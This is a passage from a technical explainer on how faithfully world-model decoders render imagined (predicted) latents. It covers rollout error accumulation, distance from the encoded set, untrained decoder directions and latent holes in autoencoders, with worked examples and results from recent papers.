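# How faithfully decoders render the imagined states of world models

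## What is a world model's decoder trained on, and what is it asked to draw?

A world model is a learned model that predicts what will happen next in an environment when an agent takes an action. Robot controllers and game-playing agents use world models to compare possible actions, and some agents learn much of their behaviour inside the model. Many world models that work from camera images convert each image into a latent, a vector or grid of vectors that represents the state of the environment, and compute the next latent from the current latent and an action. People cannot read a latent, so researchers often add a decoder, a neural network that turns a latent into an image.

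Decoders nearly always learn from latents encoded from real images. Researchers then use them to draw latents that no image produced, such as a prediction several steps ahead or a subgoal that a planner proposed. A decoder that reconstructs real images well may still draw these latents inaccurately.

### Encoder, predictor and decoder

For example, in Push-T, a common test in robot-learning research, a circular agent pushes a T-shaped block to a target position and angle. The scene is simulated and seen from above. The observation o is one picture of the scene, and the action a is a command to move the agent to a given position.

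The encoder E maps the picture to a latent, z = E(o). Latents vary widely in size, and some contain more numbers than the image they encode. For Push-T, *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026) reduces each 224 × 224 picture to 192 numbers. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) turns a 256 × 256 video frame into a 16 × 16 grid of vectors with 1,408 numbers each, about 360,000 in total, compared with roughly 197,000 colour values in the frame.

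The predictor F takes a latent and an action and returns an estimate of the next latent. The same pairing of an encoder with an action-conditioned predictor appears in *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (2026) and in many other recent systems, though the predictor often also receives a few earlier latents and readings of the robot's own position. Starting from the encoded current picture z_0, the predictor computes

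ẑ_1 = F(z_0, a_0), then ẑ_2 = F(ẑ_1, a_1), and in general ẑ_{k+1} = F(ẑ_k, a_k).

The hat marks an imagined latent, which the predictor produces without an image of that moment. The whole sequence is called a rollout. If the agent actually takes those actions and a camera records o_k, the encoder gives z_k = E(o_k), the encoded latent for the same moment. In a deterministic environment, a perfect predictor would make ẑ_k equal to z_k.

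Predictors usually learn by teacher forcing. During training, the predictor F receives an encoded latent z_t and the recorded action a_t, and the loss penalises the distance between its output and the next encoded latent z_{t+1}. Every latent it receives is the encoding of a real picture. In a rollout, F receives its own output after the first step, so its errors can accumulate.

A planner can use the encoder and predictor without producing an image. It encodes a picture of the goal as z_g, rolls out many candidate action sequences, and picks the one whose last imagined latent is closest to z_g. The decoder D lets people see what the latents represent. D(E(o)) is a reconstruction, which can be compared with the original picture o. D(ẑ_k) is an image of the predicted state k steps ahead.

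### Three arrangements

A typical decoder learns by minimising the average, over the training images o, of

‖D(E(o)) − o‖².

The imagined latent ẑ_k does not appear in this expression. The loss trains D to draw encoded latents well, and it constrains D(ẑ_k) only to the extent that ẑ_k resembles one of them. This holds for all three common arrangements, which differ in when the decoder learns and whether it shapes the latents.

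PlaNet, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues published in 2019, and its successor Dreamer train the encoder, predictor and decoder together. The state in these models has a recurrent part, which carries the history, and a random part, which the model computes either with the current image (the posterior) or without it (the prior). During training, the decoder rebuilds the current image from the recurrent part and the posterior. The reconstruction error also trains the encoder, so the state comes to hold the information the decoder needs to produce a good picture. A separate loss term pulls the prior and the posterior together. Dreamer trains its policy, which chooses actions, on long sequences of prior states. The decoder doesn't have to draw these states during training and does so only when researchers want to see a rollout.

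The Dreamer 4 recipe, from Hafner, Wilson Yan and Timothy Lillicrap in 2025, first trains an image tokenizer, an encoder and decoder pair, to compress video frames and rebuild them. It then freezes the tokenizer and trains a separate dynamics model to predict the tokenizer's latents. The decoder finishes training before any imagined latent exists, so it cannot adapt to the latents the dynamics model produces.

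The third arrangement starts from a world model with no decoder. Joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), which Yann LeCun proposed in 2022, learn by predicting latents and never reconstruct an image. To get pictures, researchers freeze the trained model, run its encoder over recorded images, and train a post-hoc decoder D to reconstruct the images from the latents. Because the decoder's training error doesn't change the frozen encoder, the latents may lack information needed to reconstruct the images. Assran and colleagues count this as an advantage for prediction, because a JEPA can ignore unpredictable detail such as the exact position of each blade of grass. The decoder must still fill in those pixels, and with a squared-error loss its best output is the average of the training images that share a latent, which looks blurry.

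A few designs fall outside this pattern. The image decoder in *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026) is trained on predicted latents. *Normalizing Flows are Capable World Models* (2026) describes an invertible encoder, so no separate decoder needs training. The inverse of the encoder returns the one image that encodes to the given latent. That image contains some of the noise added to observations during training, which an optional clean-up step removes for display.

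### The decoder of V-JEPA 2-AC

V-JEPA 2-AC, the robot version of V-JEPA 2, is a clear case of the post-hoc arrangement. Assran and colleagues first trained the encoder on more than a million hours of internet video. They then froze it and trained a predictor of about 300 million parameters on less than 62 hours of video from Droid, a public collection of recordings of a table-top robot arm. Each training clip has 16 frames, and the teacher-forcing loss is the mean absolute difference between predicted and encoded latents over the 15 transitions. The team added a rollout loss in which the predictor takes two steps, using its own first output as the input to the second. The decoder is not trained on any of the predictor's outputs.

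Assran and colleagues trained the decoder on Droid clips processed by the frozen encoder. It decoded each frame separately and was trained for 150,000 optimisation steps to minimise the squared pixel error. The network is large but simple. It maps one latent to one image in a single pass without random sampling, unlike the diffusion decoders that some other systems use. They chose this design because they wanted to use the decoder to inspect rollouts, and one that processed whole videos or sampled its output could add motion or detail of its own. They then applied it to the predictor's outputs without further training.

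Their main figure has three rows. The top row shows real frames from a robot in their own lab, the middle row shows the same frames after encoding and decoding, and the bottom row shows a decoded rollout that starts from one real frame and follows the recorded actions. In the middle row, the arm and the objects are recognisable but the background is blurry, which the team attributes partly to the decoder's limited capacity. In the bottom row, the arm moves correctly and the shelf stays in place, but the cup ends slightly lower than in reality. They attribute this to accumulated prediction error.

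That reading is plausible, since the decoder places the cup acceptably in the middle row, where it works from encoded latents. But it assumes that the decoder handles imagined latents the same way, which one trajectory cannot establish. The team also tested its robots in labs that do not appear in Droid, so even for the reconstructions the decoder has to draw a room outside its training data.

A second comparison gives firmer evidence. The team ran the predictor twice with the same arm movements, once with the gripper closed around the cup and once with it open. In the decoded pictures, the cup moves with the closed gripper and stays still with the open one. A decoder without random sampling returns the same picture for the same latent, so this difference must come from the predicted latents. The predictor therefore distinguishes the two cases, though the pictures might still show the cup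 in the wrong place.

### How common the practice is

Several papers from 2026 train a decoder on the latents of encoded images, then use it to draw predicted states. In *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), a slow planner proposes intermediate states for a fast planner to reach. The researchers fitted one decoder to frozen V-JEPA 2 latents from Droid and another to frozen latents of Push-T images from DINOv2, a general-purpose vision model. They then used the decoders to draw the proposed intermediate states, all of which are predictions. Zhang and colleagues did the same for a model with several levels of latents and drew pictures for each level.

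As a precaution, *Valdi* (2026) trains its decoder on frames collected by running the same model whose latents the decoder will draw. The researchers argue that the decoded futures therefore reflect the model's predictions faithfully and do not come from a mapping outside the decoder's training distribution. This removes one mismatch, because the decoder has been trained on the kinds of situations the agent gets into. But the training latents still come from the frozen encoder, while the latents for the futures in the figures come from the dynamics model, so matching the scenes does not show that the two kinds of latent match.

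*LePlanner* (2026), which trains a controller inside a world model with 192-number latents, is more explicit about how good each decoder is. The decoder for TwoRooms, a simple navigation task, reaches a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 54.8 decibels on held-out episodes, which corresponds to a typical pixel error of about 0.2 per cent of the brightness range. The Push-T decoder's error is 3.7 times smaller than that of a baseline that always draws the average training image. Its pictures are accurate enough to locate the block and the agent, but the paper warns against treating their blur as evidence about the world model. Both scores are for recorded frames and do not measure how well the decoders draw the predictor's output. The TwoRooms score still makes it more likely that a visible fault in a rollout picture comes from the predictor.

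### What people use the pictures for

Decoders are most often used for debugging. LePlanner's decoder draws what the controller imagined beside what then happened, so that a researcher can see where the two differ. To keep the pictures from influencing the results, its researchers kept the decoder out of the control loop and drew goal markers only on copies of the images. In *Latent Goal Prediction from Language for Model-Based Planning*, Barbeau, Roy and colleagues (2026) trained a small decoder on the frozen latents of two rival models to check whether those latents hold enough spatial information to rebuild the scene.

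Pictures also let people read a plan. Barbeau and colleagues' system takes an instruction such as "Close the drawer" and predicts a series of latent subgoals between the present state and the finished task. When decoded, the subgoals look like a storyboard. A robot's supervisor could check the storyboard before the arm moves and stop a plan that would end badly. In these papers the storyboards are illustrations, and the controllers act on the latents.

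Valdi also uses decoded images for measurement. To show that the model can imagine varied futures, its researchers generated 100 from one starting state, decoded the final states, and selected the four that looked least alike. They computed LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two images look to people, on decoded images. Any error the decoder makes on imagined latents therefore affects the reported score.

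### Fidelity to the world and fidelity to the latent

A picture of an imagined state can be faithful in two senses. It has fidelity to the world if it matches the observation that actually occurred, and fidelity to the latent if it shows what the latent holds for the parts of the model that use it (the predictor, the policy, and the reward head, which estimates how well things are going). Suppose the agent in Push-T shoves the end of the T and the block turns by 40 degrees, but the predictor underestimates the push and its latent represents a turn of 20 degrees. A decoder that draws the block at 20 degrees is faithful to the latent but not to the world. If it draws the block at 40 degrees instead, perhaps because such pictures were frequent in training, the picture matches the world by luck and hides the predictor's mistake.

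A decoded picture can be wrong about the world because it accurately shows the latent, as in an example from Zhang and colleagues. One of their environments has four rooms, a red dot that the agent controls, and a blue dot that wanders by itself and occasionally jumps to a random place. The higher levels of their model predict further ahead, where the jumps make the blue dot hard to forecast. In pictures decoded from those levels, the blue dot fades while the red dot stays visible. Probes, which are small networks trained to read positions from the latents, also become unable to recover the blue dot's position but still recover the red dot's, which indicates that the latents had largely lost the blue dot too.

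A decoder may also draw objects that the latent does not encode, but this is harder to confirm. *Diffusion-Steering-Based MPC with a JEPA World Action Model* (2026) shows decoded rollouts of Push-T and a block-lifting task, with distractor objects in both scenes. In Push-T, the distractors almost vanish from the imagined frames, which agrees with the paper's probe results. In the lifting task, a distractor block sometimes appears in the wrong place. The researchers believe the decoder made it up, but they report no test of this. If they are right, the extra block makes the picture look more like the real scene, which did contain one, but represent the latent less accurately.

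The kind of fidelity that matters depends on how the decoder is used. To check a predictor against recorded video, a person can compare the decoded pixels with the recording. But there is no recording of the future when someone reviews a robot's plan before it moves. The robot will act on the latent, so the decoded image needs to match the latent. If the latent has the block at 20 degrees and the decoder draws it at 40, the reviewer approves a different plan from the one the robot will follow.

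## How do imagined latents come to differ from encoded ones?

In the Push-T example, the imagined latent is wrong because it represents a 20-degree turn when the real block turned 40 degrees. The encoder would still produce nearly the same vector from a real picture of the block turned 20 degrees, and the training data probably contain such pictures. A predictor can also output a vector that the encoder would not produce from any picture. Researchers often call both errors drift, but they have different causes and cause different problems for the decoder.

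### Distance from the truth and distance from the encoded set

The distance from the truth is the distance between the imagined latent and the encoded latent for the same moment:

e_k = ‖ẑ_k − z_k‖.

The distance from the encoded set S is the distance to its nearest member:

r(ẑ_k) = min ‖ẑ_k − z‖ over all z in S.

If z_k belongs to S, it is one of the candidates in that minimum, so r(ẑ_k) cannot exceed e_k. An imagined latent close to the true one is then also close to the encoded set. But an imagined latent can be close to the encoded set and far from the true one, as in the Push-T example, where r is almost zero and e is large.

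The latent z_k can itself lie outside S when the agent reaches a situation that the training data do not cover. In general, r(ẑ_k) ≤ e_k + r(z_k), so the decoder can receive an off-distribution latent even when the prediction is perfect.

Latents inside the encoded set S can be wrong in different ways. *MEND* (2026), which describes a detector for faulty predictions, distinguishes between the states an agent could reach from its current position under any action and the smaller group it could reach under the action it took. Suppose an agent with a wall immediately to its right is commanded to move right. A latent that places it one step to the left represents a state it could have reached with a different action. A latent that places it on the far side of the wall represents a state that no single action could produce. Both latents may still lie in S, since a camera could have recorded the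 agent in either place at some other time.

De Freitas, Ziakas and Russo (2026), in *Generating Critic-Guided Synthetic Experience in Latent World Models*, measured how far predicted latents were from the truth and from the nearest encoded latent in a JEPA that predicts how a simulated robot arm moves a cube. The average distance from the truth was 1.77 after one video frame, 3.40 after five frames (one step of the predictor), 6.10 after ten and 16.54 after fifty. Two latents from the data are about 7.4 apart on average, so after ten frames the prediction was almost as far from the truth as an arbitrary other state would be. Yet the states that the predictor generated in a single step were only about 0.62 from the nearest encoded latent, and their lengths matched those of encoded latents.

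These figures suggest that a one-step prediction in this model differs much more from the correct latent than from familiar ones. The comparison is rough because the 0.62 comes from states generated with actions that the team had adjusted to raise their estimated value, while the 3.40 comes from a separate test of prediction error. The paper also doesn't give the usual distance between neighbouring encoded latents, which would show whether 0.62 is small.

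At fifty frames, however, the average distance was 16.54. Encoded latents in this model have a length of about 7.8, so two of them can be at most about 15.6 apart, when they point in opposite directions. The latents in many of the long rollouts had therefore probably grown beyond the usual length and left the encoded set.

### How one-step errors add up

During a rollout the predictor receives its own last output, so an error at one step shifts the input to the next. Song, Wang and Li (2026), in *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization*, give the usual bound on the result, which needs two assumptions. One is that the predictor F, starting from a true encoded latent, makes an error of at most ε in a single step. The other is that F is Lipschitz with constant L, which means that two inputs a distance d apart lead to outputs at most L·d apart:

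‖F(z, a) − F(z′, a)‖ ≤ L‖z − z′‖.

To see how the error at step k + 1 depends on the error at step k, insert F(z_k, a_k), the prediction that F would have made from the true latent:

e_{k+1} = ‖F(ẑ_k, a_k) − z_{k+1}‖
≤ ‖F(ẑ_k, a_k) − F(z_k, a_k)‖ + ‖F(z_k, a_k) − z_{k+1}‖
≤ L·e_k + ε.

The old error grows or shrinks by a factor of at most L, and the new step adds at most ε. A rollout starts from an encoded latent, so e_0 = 0. Then e_1 ≤ ε, e_2 ≤ ε(1 + L), and in general

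e_k ≤ ε(1 + L + L² + … + L^(k−1)).

The sum equals kε when L = 1 and ε(L^k − 1)/(L − 1) otherwise. With ε = 0.01, it gives these limits:

| Steps | L = 0.9 | L = 1 | L = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.065 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| 50 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 11.6 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1,378 |

After ten steps, the values in the three columns are still close. After fifty, the limit for L = 1.1 is more than a hundred times the limit for L = 0.9. When L is below 1, old errors shrink at each step, so the total can never exceed ε/(1 − L), which is 0.1 here. When L is above 1, the earliest error contributes the most because it has passed through the predictor the most times.

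Song and Cai (2026), in *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models*, add a term L^k·e_0 to the error limit for rollouts that start from an inaccurate latent. At L = 1.1, fifty steps could multiply the starting error by 117. The real error can stay far below the limit. In experiments on models whose state is a network of connected nodes, they estimated the factor that corresponds to L for seven kinds of network. The smallest estimate was 8.7, which would allow enormous errors after 32 steps. The median error barely changed between 4 and 32 steps, although 5 of the 21 runs diverged.

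The limit is loose because it assumes that every error points in the direction that the predictor stretches most. In practice, errors can cancel or point in directions that the predictor shrinks. The error also can't grow indefinitely if the predictor keeps its outputs in the usual range. On a chaotic equation, for example, the rollouts in *Rollout-Decoded Reconstruction for Long-Horizon Prediction in Latent World Models* (2026) drifted until they were about as far from the truth as two unrelated states are from each other, then levelled off.

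Errors do not always cancel, though. *LongForcing* (2026) tracks the average value of each latent channel in long video rollouts. Past the short horizon that training covered, each channel's average moved further and further from its normal value in the same direction, so the errors added up.

Neither ε nor L is easy to obtain for a trained model. The training loss gives an average error, while ε is the maximum. L has to hold between z_k and ẑ_k even when ẑ_k is outside the encoded set, where no training example constrains F.

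The derivation concerns only the distance from the true latent. If the true latent belongs to the encoded set, a very small limit on that distance also keeps the imagined latent near the set. But a limit of 0.5 allows an error that moves the latent along the set to a different state, or one of the same size that moves it off the set. A predictor may also return a stray rollout to a familiar region, which reduces r while e stays large.

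Song, Wang and Li avoid the feedback by training a network to predict a whole series of future latents in one pass. The sum above doesn't apply within the series, and each latent has only the error of its own prediction. A single prediction can still produce an off-distribution latent.

### How a single step can leave the encoded set

Suppose an encoder places every latent on a circle of radius 1, and that from the current state two futures are equally likely, with latents (1, 0) and (0, 1). A ball that drops onto the edge of a wedge and falls to one side or the other would be such a case. The predictor has to give one output p, and with squared error its expected loss is

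½‖p − (1, 0)‖² + ½‖p − (0, 1)‖².

The best prediction p is the average of the two futures, (0.5, 0.5), which has an expected loss of 0.5. Predicting one of the real futures would double the expected loss to 1, because the prediction would be exactly right half the time and wrong by a squared distance of 2 the other half. A perfectly trained predictor therefore outputs (0.5, 0.5), which is 0.71 from either future and 0.29 from the circle. No observation encodes to this point.

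More data or a larger network would not change this result. The result is consistent with the bound because the one-step error ε is at least 0.71 here, even though the predictor is optimal for its loss.

The mean absolute error used to train V-JEPA 2-AC only partly avoids the problem, because it favours the median of each coordinate. If (1, 0) has a 60% chance, the median is (1, 0), which lies on the circle. But if (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0) are equally likely, the median of both coordinates is 0, and the predictor outputs the centre of the circle.

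Dreamer models reduce the problem by predicting probabilities and drawing a sample. The random part of the state has several variables, 32 in a common configuration, each with a fixed list of possible values. The model computes the recurrent part first, then draws these variables independently. Suppose there are two equally likely futures, and two of the variables are both A in one future and both B in the other. Independent draws give one A and one B half the time, which matches neither future. The recurrent part can carry the sampled values into later steps, but it cannot coordinate the draws within a step.

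*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), a survey from Shanghai AI Laboratory, lists branching futures, partial observation, and abrupt changes such as contact between objects among the reasons long rollouts are brittle. In Zhang and colleagues' four-room environment, a blue dot jumps at random, so the future branches at every jump. One plausible reason the dot faded from the latents that predicted furthest ahead is that they averaged over its many possible positions.

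Measuring how often rollouts leave the encoded set is harder than measuring their distance from the truth, because nobody can list every latent that the encoder could produce. The researchers behind *Normalizing Flows are Capable World Models* compare whole populations of latents. They fixed 50,000 reference states from the training data and 50,000 starting points that the models had not trained on. From each starting point they rolled out the model under the recorded actions, then computed the Fréchet distance between the predicted latents and the reference. This distance treats each population as a Gaussian cloud with mean m and covariance C:

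‖m − m_R‖² + tr(C + C_R − 2(C·C_R)^½),

where m_R and C_R belong to the reference.

They then did the same for the encoded latents of what really happened. This control is necessary because real futures also differ somewhat from the training data. In tests that included twenty-step rollouts of the video game Boxing, their own model's predictions stayed close to its control, while those of DreamerV3 and JEDI, another latent world model, moved further from theirs.

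That is direct evidence that some rollouts leave the usual region, but it has two limitations. First, the researchers tested one trained copy of each model, so the comparison does not show how much the result varies between training runs. Second, the Fréchet distance depends only on means and covariances. For example, points spread evenly around the unit circle have mean zero and a variance of 0.5 in each coordinate. A Gaussian cloud with the same mean and covariance is at Fréchet distance zero from them, though practically none of its points lie on the circle. A low distance therefore does not rule out latents like the one in the averaging example.

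### Measurements on a driving model and a drone model

Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Dreamer-SAC*, trained a Dreamer-style model to drive in the MetaDrive simulator from camera images and laser range readings. To measure the model's error, they drew 512 random trajectories from the agent's stored experience. They started a rollout from each trajectory's real initial state and gave the model the actions the car had taken, so any difference from the recorded trajectory came from the model and not from a change in driving.

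The cosine similarity between real and predicted states fell from 0.438 after one step to 0.371 after five, where 1 means the vectors point the same way and 0 means they are perpendicular. Over the same steps, the average error of the predicted reward rose from 0.855 to 3.698.

Li and colleagues conclude that short rollouts are reliable and that errors gradually accumulate. The similarities support the second claim better than the first. The cosine similarity of 0.438 at the first step corresponds to an angle of about 64 degrees, and the next four steps add only about four degrees, so most of the gap appears before the model receives any of its own predictions as input. Some of this gap may be harmless, because if the compared vectors include Dreamer's random part, two samples from a perfect prior would also differ. The paper has no baseline for that difference.

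The growth in reward error may also come from a minority of the rollouts. A collision loses 40 points in this task, and the model predicted large penalties more often than they occurred. One falsely predicted crash in every eleven rollouts would produce an average error of 3.7.

The reward head raises the same difficulty as a decoder, because it was trained on posterior states but applied to prior states in the rollouts. The error could come from a latent that represents the wrong traffic situation, or from a reward head that predicts the wrong reward for an unfamiliar latent. Either way, the agent did worse with longer rollouts, earning an average return of 371 when it learned from five-step rollouts and 286 when it learned from twenty-step ones.

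Rao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SkyJEPA*, isolated the error that comes from feeding a model's predictions back into it. Their model forecasts the flight of a quadrotor drone from its recent positions, velocities, orientations and motor forces, without a camera. They ran it over the same horizon with the true past states as input (teacher forcing) and with its own predictions as input (free-running). The ratio of free-running error to teacher-forced error is near 1 when feeding predictions back adds little error.

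For a baseline that predicts the drone's physical state directly, the ratio passed 1 at about step 12 and reached about 2.4 at step 60, three seconds into the flight. SkyJEPA, which predicts latents, reached only about 1.4. Its ratio was higher during the first ten steps, but both errors are tiny there and the ratio is unstable. Each new step also added less error for SkyJEPA, about 0.11 against 0.23 at the end.

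The comparison supports the idea that a compact latent space can slow the accumulation of error. It does not measure e_k or r, because Rao and colleagues computed both errors in physical units, after a separate network had converted the latents into positions and velocities. SkyJEPA's average position error in open-loop tests was 5.56 metres when that network was an ordinary small one, and 1.43 metres when it only corrected the equations of motion, starting from the drone's known state. The latent dynamics model was the same in both cases, so most of the 5.56 metres came from the conversion.

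### Error inside and outside the encoded set

*A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (You, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) connects the two distances to planning. It uses "data manifold" to mean the region of latent space that the training data fill, which corresponds to the encoded set. It starts with a planner that predicts the cost of many candidate plans and executes the one with the lowest predicted cost. Let g be the largest gap between predicted and true cost among the candidates. The chosen plan's true cost is at most its predicted cost plus g. Its predicted cost is no higher than the best plan's predicted cost, which is at most the best plan's true cost plus g. The chosen plan's true cost can therefore exceed the best plan's by at most 2g.

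They then split the predictor's one-step error according to where the latent lies. They assume that the error at a latent z is at most

δ_0 + c·r(z),

where δ_0 is the on-manifold residual, the error that remains on familiar latents, and c measures how quickly the predictor becomes inaccurate away from them. The second term is the off-manifold divergence. For a linear predictor with transition matrix A, the error after H steps is at most

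(1 + ‖A‖ + ‖A²‖ + … + ‖A^(H−1)‖)·(δ_0 + c·r_max),

where r_max is the largest distance from the manifold along the way. The sum has the same role as the powers of L in the earlier bound. The difference is that ε now has two parts, and the validation loss, an average over recorded data, measures only δ_0. A predictor could have zero error on every recorded state and an arbitrarily large error on the states that a planner's actions reach.

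Synthetic systems show the effect. In one, actions kept the state on the manifold, δ_0 was 0.63, and the planner found the best plan. In another, actions could push the state off the manifold. δ_0 was almost the same, 0.64, but the planner's result had a cost 11.9 units higher than the best plan's.

There is less evidence from trained models. You et al. trained JEPA-style models on the TwoRoom navigation task and on Push-T, with three random seeds for each training method. On Push-T, three models trained on one-step prediction had similar validation losses (0.0089, 0.0101 and 0.0103) but succeeded in 78 to 92 per cent of trials. Over all runs, the rank correlation between validation loss and success was 0.024, so the loss was almost no help in predicting which model would plan better. A score for prediction accuracy on states the planner reached had a rank correlation of 0.62 with success.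 They also estimated how strongly the predictor magnifies a disturbance that leaves the manifold, and this estimate rose to 10 or 11 during training while the one-step error fell to about 0.01.

You et al. caution that three seeds are too few and that one weak run accounts for part of the spread. They did not measure c directly, but used their magnification figure as a stand-in. Choosing models by the better-correlated score did not beat choosing them by success rate. The theory also assumes a linear predictor, but the trained predictors are nonlinear.

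Cheung and He (2026), in *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance in JEPA World Models*, found a similar result with a more controlled design. They trained a released Push-T model for five more epochs with three seeds and tested every checkpoint. In the first epoch, the one-step error fell by 32 per cent and planning success rose from 90.0 to 94.4 per cent. Across the fifteen checkpoints from the end of that epoch onwards, the error kept falling but success did not rise (correlation −0.010). Including the original model makes the correlation −0.88, almost entirely because of the changes in the first epoch.

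One-step error can thus reveal a large difference between models and still be useless for ranking good ones. With only 50 trajectories each, the tests also could not have detected gains smaller than about 4 to 7 percentage points.

Cheung and He also grouped the trials by how often the block's starting position occurred in the training data. The original model succeeded about 18 percentage points less often from rare positions than from common ones, and it also predicted the block's position one step ahead less accurately from rare positions. These positions are still inside the encoded set, but at its thinly covered edges. Resampling the training data to raise the share of rare positions from 27 to 44 per cent did not detectably improve the block predictions or planning from those positions.

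## What does a decoder draw for a latent it never met in training?

A decoder is a function from vectors to images, so it returns an image for any vector of the right size, including one that no observation could produce. Its training loss constrains the image only for latents in the training data. For any other latent, the image depends on the decoder's initial weights, its architecture and how training changed the weights. A decoder has no built-in way to signal that a latent is unfamiliar.

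### A decoder with two weights

Suppose a latent has two numbers, z = (z1, z2), and the picture is a single pixel. The encoder maps a pixel of brightness s to (s, 0), so the encoded set lies on the horizontal axis. The decoder is

D(z) = w1·z1 + w2·z2,

and its loss on one training latent is (D(z) − s)². The gradients are

∂/∂w1 = 2(D(z) − s)·s and ∂/∂w2 = 2(D(z) − s)·0 = 0.

Gradient descent moves w1 to 1, which makes every reconstruction exact, and leaves w2 at its initial value. Infinitely many other settings of the weights would minimise the loss equally well. *Side Effects of Learning from Low-dimensional Data Embedded in a Euclidean Space* (He, Tsai and Ward, 2022) analyses the same problem for inputs of any size.

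Suppose the predictor outputs (0.4, 3), which is a distance of 3 from the encoded set. If w2 = 0, the decoder draws 0.4, the same as for (0.4, 0). If w2 = 0.5, it draws 0.4 + 1.5 = 1.9, almost twice the brightness of a white pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. Both decoders reconstruct every real image perfectly, so testing them on held-out images would not reveal the difference.

Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, pulls w2 towards zero, but it can be very slow. *CF-JEPA* (Byrd, Wright and Ha, 2026) uses a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ and a decay of 10⁻³ for its world models. With those settings, 100,000 steps would shrink w2 by about half a per cent. Noise in the unused coordinate gives w2 a gradient, as He and colleagues also show, but the gradient is weak if the noise is small.

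A reward head learns from the same latents but has its own weights. Suppose it computes R(z) = v1·z1 + v2·z2 and the true reward is 2s. Training sets v1 to 2 and leaves v2 at its initial value, say −1. The reward head then returns 0.8 − 3 = −2.2 for (0.4, 3). If w2 = 0, a person sees an ordinary pixel while the policy receives a large penalty. If instead w2 = 0.5 and v2 = 0, the picture looks broken but the predicted reward is a normal 0.8. So how strange a decoded picture looks is a poor guide to how the rest of the model will respond to the latent.

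### Untrained directions in larger networks

Real decoders have many layers and are not linear, but part of the result survives. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, studied classifiers with one hidden layer whose training inputs all lie on a flat subspace. The inputs have d coordinates, and ℓ directions are perpendicular to the subspace. In those ℓ directions, the first-layer weights keep their random initial values. With high probability, the slope of the output in the perpendicular directions, at a point on the subspace, is at least

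√(kℓ / 2md),

where m is the number of hidden units and k is the number that are active at that point. If half the units are active and the data leave nine tenths of the directions unused, the bound is about 0.47. A short step off the data can then change the output a great deal. Smaller initial weights, or a penalty on large weights, reduce the effect.

World-model latents often leave directions unused. A V-JEPA 2 latent, for example, has far more numbers than its frame has colour values. A smooth encoder can't spread images over more dimensions than the images have, so at least 160,000 directions lead off the encoded set around any encoded latent. The theorem does not apply directly, because an encoded set is curved. A curved set can extend in many directions across its different parts, so training can change some weights that would stay fixed if the set were flat.

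The two-weight example also suggests where texture artefacts come from. A picture with many pixels has a separate pair of weights for each pixel p:

D_p(z) = a_p·z1 + w_p·z2.

If the weights w_p keep their random initial values, the picture of (0.4, 3) is the picture of (0.4, 0) plus three times a random pattern. The pattern is the same in every scene and gets stronger as the latent moves further from the encoded set. Many decoders apply the same weights at every cell of a latent grid, which would repeat the pattern in every patch.

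Latents far from the training data can produce a very different picture. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) found that as inputs move further away, a network's output often approaches a constant, close to the best answer it could give without seeing the input. For a decoder trained with squared-error loss, that constant is the average training image, which LePlanner used as a baseline for its Push-T decoder. That image would show a clean table with a faint smear where the block and agent usually are, and it could easily look as if the predictor had lost track of both objects.

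This tendency is compatible with the steep slopes that Melamed and colleagues found, because they measured those slopes at the data itself. The decoder might add texture to the image of a latent just outside the encoded set and return something like the average image for one much further away. How far away the latent must be for that average to appear depends on the network.

### Empty regions in autoencoder latent spaces

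Researchers met the same problem earlier in variational autoencoders (VAEs). A VAE's encoder maps each image x to a probability distribution over latents, q(z|x), and during training the decoder receives latents drawn from these distributions. To generate a new image, the decoder instead receives a latent drawn from a fixed prior p(z), usually a standard Gaussian.

Averaging the encoder's distributions over the N training images gives the aggregate posterior:

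q(z) = (1/N)·(q(z|x_1) + … + q(z|x_N)).

*Demystifying Variational Diffusion Models* (2024) describes the "hole problem", in which some regions have high density under p, the distribution sampled at generation, but low density under q, the distribution of training latents. The decoder therefore often has to draw latents that it rarely or never saw in training. *D2C* (2021) defines a hole as a region that contains at least a share δ of the prior's probability and at most a share ε of the aggregate posterior's. If the hole's shares are 0.1 and 0.00001, one generated image in ten comes from it on average, yet a set of 10,000 training latents would have none in it about 90 per cent of the time.

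The VAE's loss pulls q towards p, as *Resampled Priors for Variational Autoencoders* (2018) explains, but the two usually still differ after training. One reason is that a hole in q adds little to the loss. The loss contains the Kullback–Leibler divergence from q to p, which is the average of ln(q/p) over latents drawn from q. Suppose q avoids a region with a tenth of the prior's probability and matches the prior's proportions everywhere else. Then q = p/0.9 wherever q is positive, and the divergence is ln(1/0.9), or about 0.105. The total loss can still fall if avoiding the region improves the reconstructions enough.

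In a world model, the predictor's distribution takes the place of the prior. Dreamer's loss includes a divergence of the same form at each step, from the posterior to the prior. If a Dreamer predictor puts a tenth of its probability on states the encoder never produces, the divergence could be the same 0.105, and a decoder drawing a long rollout would often receive such states.

Decoders tend to produce bad output from holes in the latent space. *Improving Variational Autoencoders with Density Gap-based Regularization* (2022) cites earlier findings of obscure and corrupted images, and of sentences with faulty syntax in text models. Being empty and decoding badly are different properties of a region, though. *A Contrastive Learning Approach for Training Variational Autoencoder Priors* (2020) defines holes by their output, as regions that do not decode to realistic samples, and adds that these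 regions often have low density under the aggregate posterior.

*On the Latent Holes of VAEs for Text Generation* (2021) tested the link on four text datasets. It looked for holes as places where the decoder's output changes abruptly, and found them densely spread through the latent space. The number of holes correlated strongly with output quality, but the results did not support the idea that holes are simply vacant regions. Text decoders may behave differently from image decoders, since a sentence can't change by a tiny amount the way a pixel can. Still, the result is a reason for caution about using distance from the encoded set as a direct measure of picture quality.

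### Familiar objects in place of unfamiliar ones

A decoder may also return a clean picture of the wrong thing. *Memorization in Overparameterized Autoencoders* (2018) gives one mechanism. Let f(x) = D(E(x)) be an autoencoder with far more weights than it needs. After training, f returns each training image x* unchanged. Near x*, a slightly different image x* + u gives

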